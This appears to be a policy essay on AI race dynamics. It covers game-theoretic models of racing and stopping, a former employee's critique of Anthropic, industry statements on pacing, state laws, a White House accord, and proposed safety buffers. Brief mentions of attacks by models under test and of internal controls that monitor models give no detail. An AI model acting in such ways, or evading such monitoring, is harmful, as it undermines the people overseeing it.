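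A firm might race to build something even if it expects a loss, because staying out doesn't protect it. Suppose building AGI has a 60 percent chance of earning the winner 100 and a 40 percent chance of making every firm lose 200. The winner's expected payoff is −20, so a firm with no competitors would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −80, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that produce such behaviour the "suicide region".

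It is unclear whether today's handful of leading developers is above or below the critical number, because that depends on how they value victory and catastrophe. Their large reserves should be good for safety if they are below it, but more money would make them less safe if they are above it.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask the same question about computing power. In their model, a developer's performance *p* and its safety *s* (the odds that it avoids causing a disaster) are

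*p* = *B* × (chips for performance)^*β* and *s* = *A* × (chips for safety)^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*

where *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer uses *c* times as many chips for both purposes, *s* changes by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, and the developer quadruples its chips. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to about 93 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, it falls to about 86 percent. When competing developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if *θ* is less than *α*/*β*. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models, so more chips could push safety either way.

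A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more worried about safety than the others. Helping a careful company gain a narrow lead can therefore backfire.

Competition can also increase safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several competing firms that all use one provider's language model. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency that reduces these errors lowers its costs and takes sales from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the combined profits of the agencies and the provider. The provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive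 the full benefit. In this model, a legal minimum raises safety spending, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the competing firms are the frontier developer's customers, so the result is little evidence about whether competition between developers would prevent the worst accidents.

### How much one careful leader can do

Many people at safety-minded companies believe that a careful developer should stay ahead, because the leader has room to take precautions and can set standards that others follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what such a developer could achieve by slowing down. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three labs each put half their computing power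 into making AI more capable. They finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops, and the others respond | – | 57% |
| A common rule makes all three nearly stop | 69 months | 6% |

The lone lab cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, but its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent, so the lab achieves about 27 percent of what the common rule would. If the lab instead cuts its share to 10 percent, it achieves only 30 percent of what the same cut would achieve if every lab made it.

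These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that real competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

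Still, restraint by one lab does some good in this model, and its rivals slow down somewhat. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down. But in Gan's model, when the labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is relatively small.

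Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, thinks the belief that Anthropic is a careful leader has weakened its caution. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. If employees believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises that stop it from falling behind become easier to justify. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable.

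He also argues that this reasoning gives Anthropic an interest in thinking badly of OpenAI, because the more Anthropic trusts its rivals, the harder it is to justify its own speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the company has a reason to keep *e* high. He credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation and several costly decisions, including a delay to its next large training run.

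This is one former employee's account, and he can't show how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic. The company declined to comment, Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. But the history of its scaling policy is consistent with the account. If he is right, Anthropic will find good objections to any shared limit that would make it lose its position, and will accept limits that barely affect it even if they have similar flaws. Zarkesh expects other labs' preferences to follow their interests too.

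### Stopping together

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, their situation resembles the race in which each developer does best by copying the other, rather than the one in which hurrying is always best.

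In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two such firms would stop. Their profits rise as they develop the technology, but so does the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. At some point each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

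The result can change if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. With a long delay, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival finds out, and neither may ever stop. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. The result also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust they probably stop.

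This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models are about different information. A developer is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, but it can stop more safely when it knows a rival has stopped. A good agreement would therefore provide for prompt reports on whether each company is keeping to it, and perhaps for less disclosure about how capable each company's unreleased models are.

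In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, and proposed shared measures of safety. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also points out that OpenAI may expect a limit based on pretraining loss to work in its favor, and that loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. A developer could keep to such a limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

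In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

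The signatures are useful evidence that senior people at rival companies want the option, which is part of what Fudenberg and Koh mean by trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government. The signatures are weaker evidence of what these people would do once slowing down became expensive. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to support common limits, because such limits relieve the pressure to keep up.

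Given the pauses that summer, the statement probably exaggerates the short-term pressure on companies. It is more plausible for a slowdown of many months.

### Rivals who would not slow down

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would only help less careful companies or countries. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and sees a threat to America's lead over China. The objection has some force, because an American rule that Chinese developers don't follow restrains only some of the world's labs.

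*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country can't treat its opponents' speed as fixed. It also argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are focusing on robots and other applications. If so, they have less reason to exploit an American delay, though leaders' beliefs about AI can change quickly.

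Another mistake in the objection is to equate spending more on safety with pausing, which delays a developer much more. By Tadepalli's equation for progress in AI software, a developer that moves 5 percent of its research chips and 5 percent of its research labour from capabilities to safety would progress about 5 percent more slowly, losing some 18 days in a year. If it moved only the chips, it would lose about 8 days. A country with a one-year lead would still have most of it after a year of either change, but a one-year pause would use up the whole lead.

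### What customers and courts would reward

Four conditions seemed to limit how much competition harmed safety in other industries. Frontier AI meets these conditions much better for everyday errors than for catastrophes.

| Condition | Everyday errors, such as faulty code or bad advice | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can judge safety | Often, after some use | Hardly at all |
| Failure is costly to the developer | Yes, through lost customers | Only up to what it can pay |
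| A regulator sets a minimum | In some uses, such as medicine | Mostly rules about disclosure |
| Failures are frequent enough to learn from | Yes | No, apart from near misses |

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects business and government customers to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often know little about the product. Customers don't see models that a company uses only internally, and the attacks of summer 2026 came from models under test. Customers may also want something that makes safety harder, as New York's drivers did. Zarkesh cites Anthropic's decision to keep offering "zero data retention" after planning to drop it. With this option, the company does not store a customer's requests, which presumably makes misuse harder to investigate.

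*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, although it expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source.

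Liability could make up for some of this. In the worked race, damages above 233 make care the better choice whatever the rival does. But 233 is more than twice the prize, and a company whose main asset is the prize couldn't pay it. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would help if insurers would cover such large losses and could tell a careful developer from a hasty one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is extinction, because the same alignment failures can cause smaller disasters, after which there would still be courts and a company to sue.

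### What the laws and the accord require

The American rules in force or about to start mostly require developers to disclose and check what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

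These laws apply to every large developer that does business in the state, so complying doesn't put a careful company at a disadvantage. None of them appears to set a minimum for testing time or safety spending. A $1 million fine is trivial compared with the billions that a month's delay could cost a company like Anthropic, so the laws probably work mainly through publicity and the threat of stricter rules.

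The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, goes further in some ways. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. In early December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. But the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't cover how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord's text suggests that governments might later turn the four steps into law, but even then each company could still choose its own speed.

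### Remedies and the resource each one protects

A remedy does most good if it protects the resource that safety work lacks, which for frontier developers seems to be time above all.

| Remedy | Resource it protects | Could one developer adopt it alone? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced safety budget | Chips and money | Yes, at modest cost | The developer relabels product work as safety |
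| Minimum testing period | Time before release | Only while it can afford delays | The developer uses the model internally before testing it |
| Outside audits | Experts' attention | Yes | Auditors are too few or too dependent on the client |
| Liability | Money for precautions | No, a legislature or court imposes it | The developer can't pay |
| Agreed pause | Time for the whole industry | No | Somebody keeps training in secret |

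A ring-fenced safety budget is the easiest measure to adopt and may achieve the least. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan's labs lose nothing by serving customers less, but a real developer would lose revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much real developers would speed up. But the weakness is real, because a rule about safety spending doesn't limit anything else.

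A minimum testing period that applies to every developer directly reduces the advantage of haste. If the law makes a hasty developer test for as long as a careful one, the hasty developer might win 55 percent of the time instead of 80, which in the worked race is enough to make both developers careful. The period should depend on how much a model has changed, and it should start before employees or AI agents use the model for other work. Choosing the right length would be difficult, and a regulator that chose badly could delay useful models for little benefit.

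Audits can show whether a developer still has the margins it promised, though they don't create spare time or chips. They would have been useful at Alaska Airlines, where nobody could see how quickly the wear was increasing. They also make other agreements easier to keep, because a company will stop more readily if it can quickly learn whether its rivals have stopped. But audits are limited by staffing, since auditors need the same scarce experts as developers, and an audit that takes 11 weeks, as METR's review of Anthropic did, may describe a company that has already changed.

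An agreed pause would protect the most time but also depend most on trust. Companies would have to detect secret training within weeks, and meetings between competitors about the pace of work could raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks American law leaves room to treat limits on research differently from agreements about prices or output. A narrow agreement might be more realistic in the short term. For example, companies could agree in advance to stop a particular kind of training after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and to let outsiders confirm that they had stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have each already done the first part on their own.

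Such rules should let a firm use part of its required reserve, under restrictions that give it a reason to restore that part. Bank capital rules already do this. Under the Basel III standards, which banking regulators from the main financial centres agreed in 2010, a bank must have high-quality capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, and is expected to hold another 2.5 percent as a buffer. It may use the buffer in a bad year, but must then limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. A bank at 6 percent, for instance, can keep lending but must retain at least 60 percent of its profits. If a bank had to hold the full 7 percent at all times, it could not use the last 2.5 points in a crisis.

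A rule for AI developers could work the same way. Suppose each developer had to reserve 5 percent of its research computing power and a fixed number of experienced staff for safety work, plus another 3 percent and some additional staff as a buffer. In an emergency, it could use the buffer for any urgent work, such as fixing a security hole. It could keep serving customers with its existing models, but it could not start its next large training run until it had refilled the buffer. Developers would therefore lose time by using the buffer, and they seem to value time more than money.
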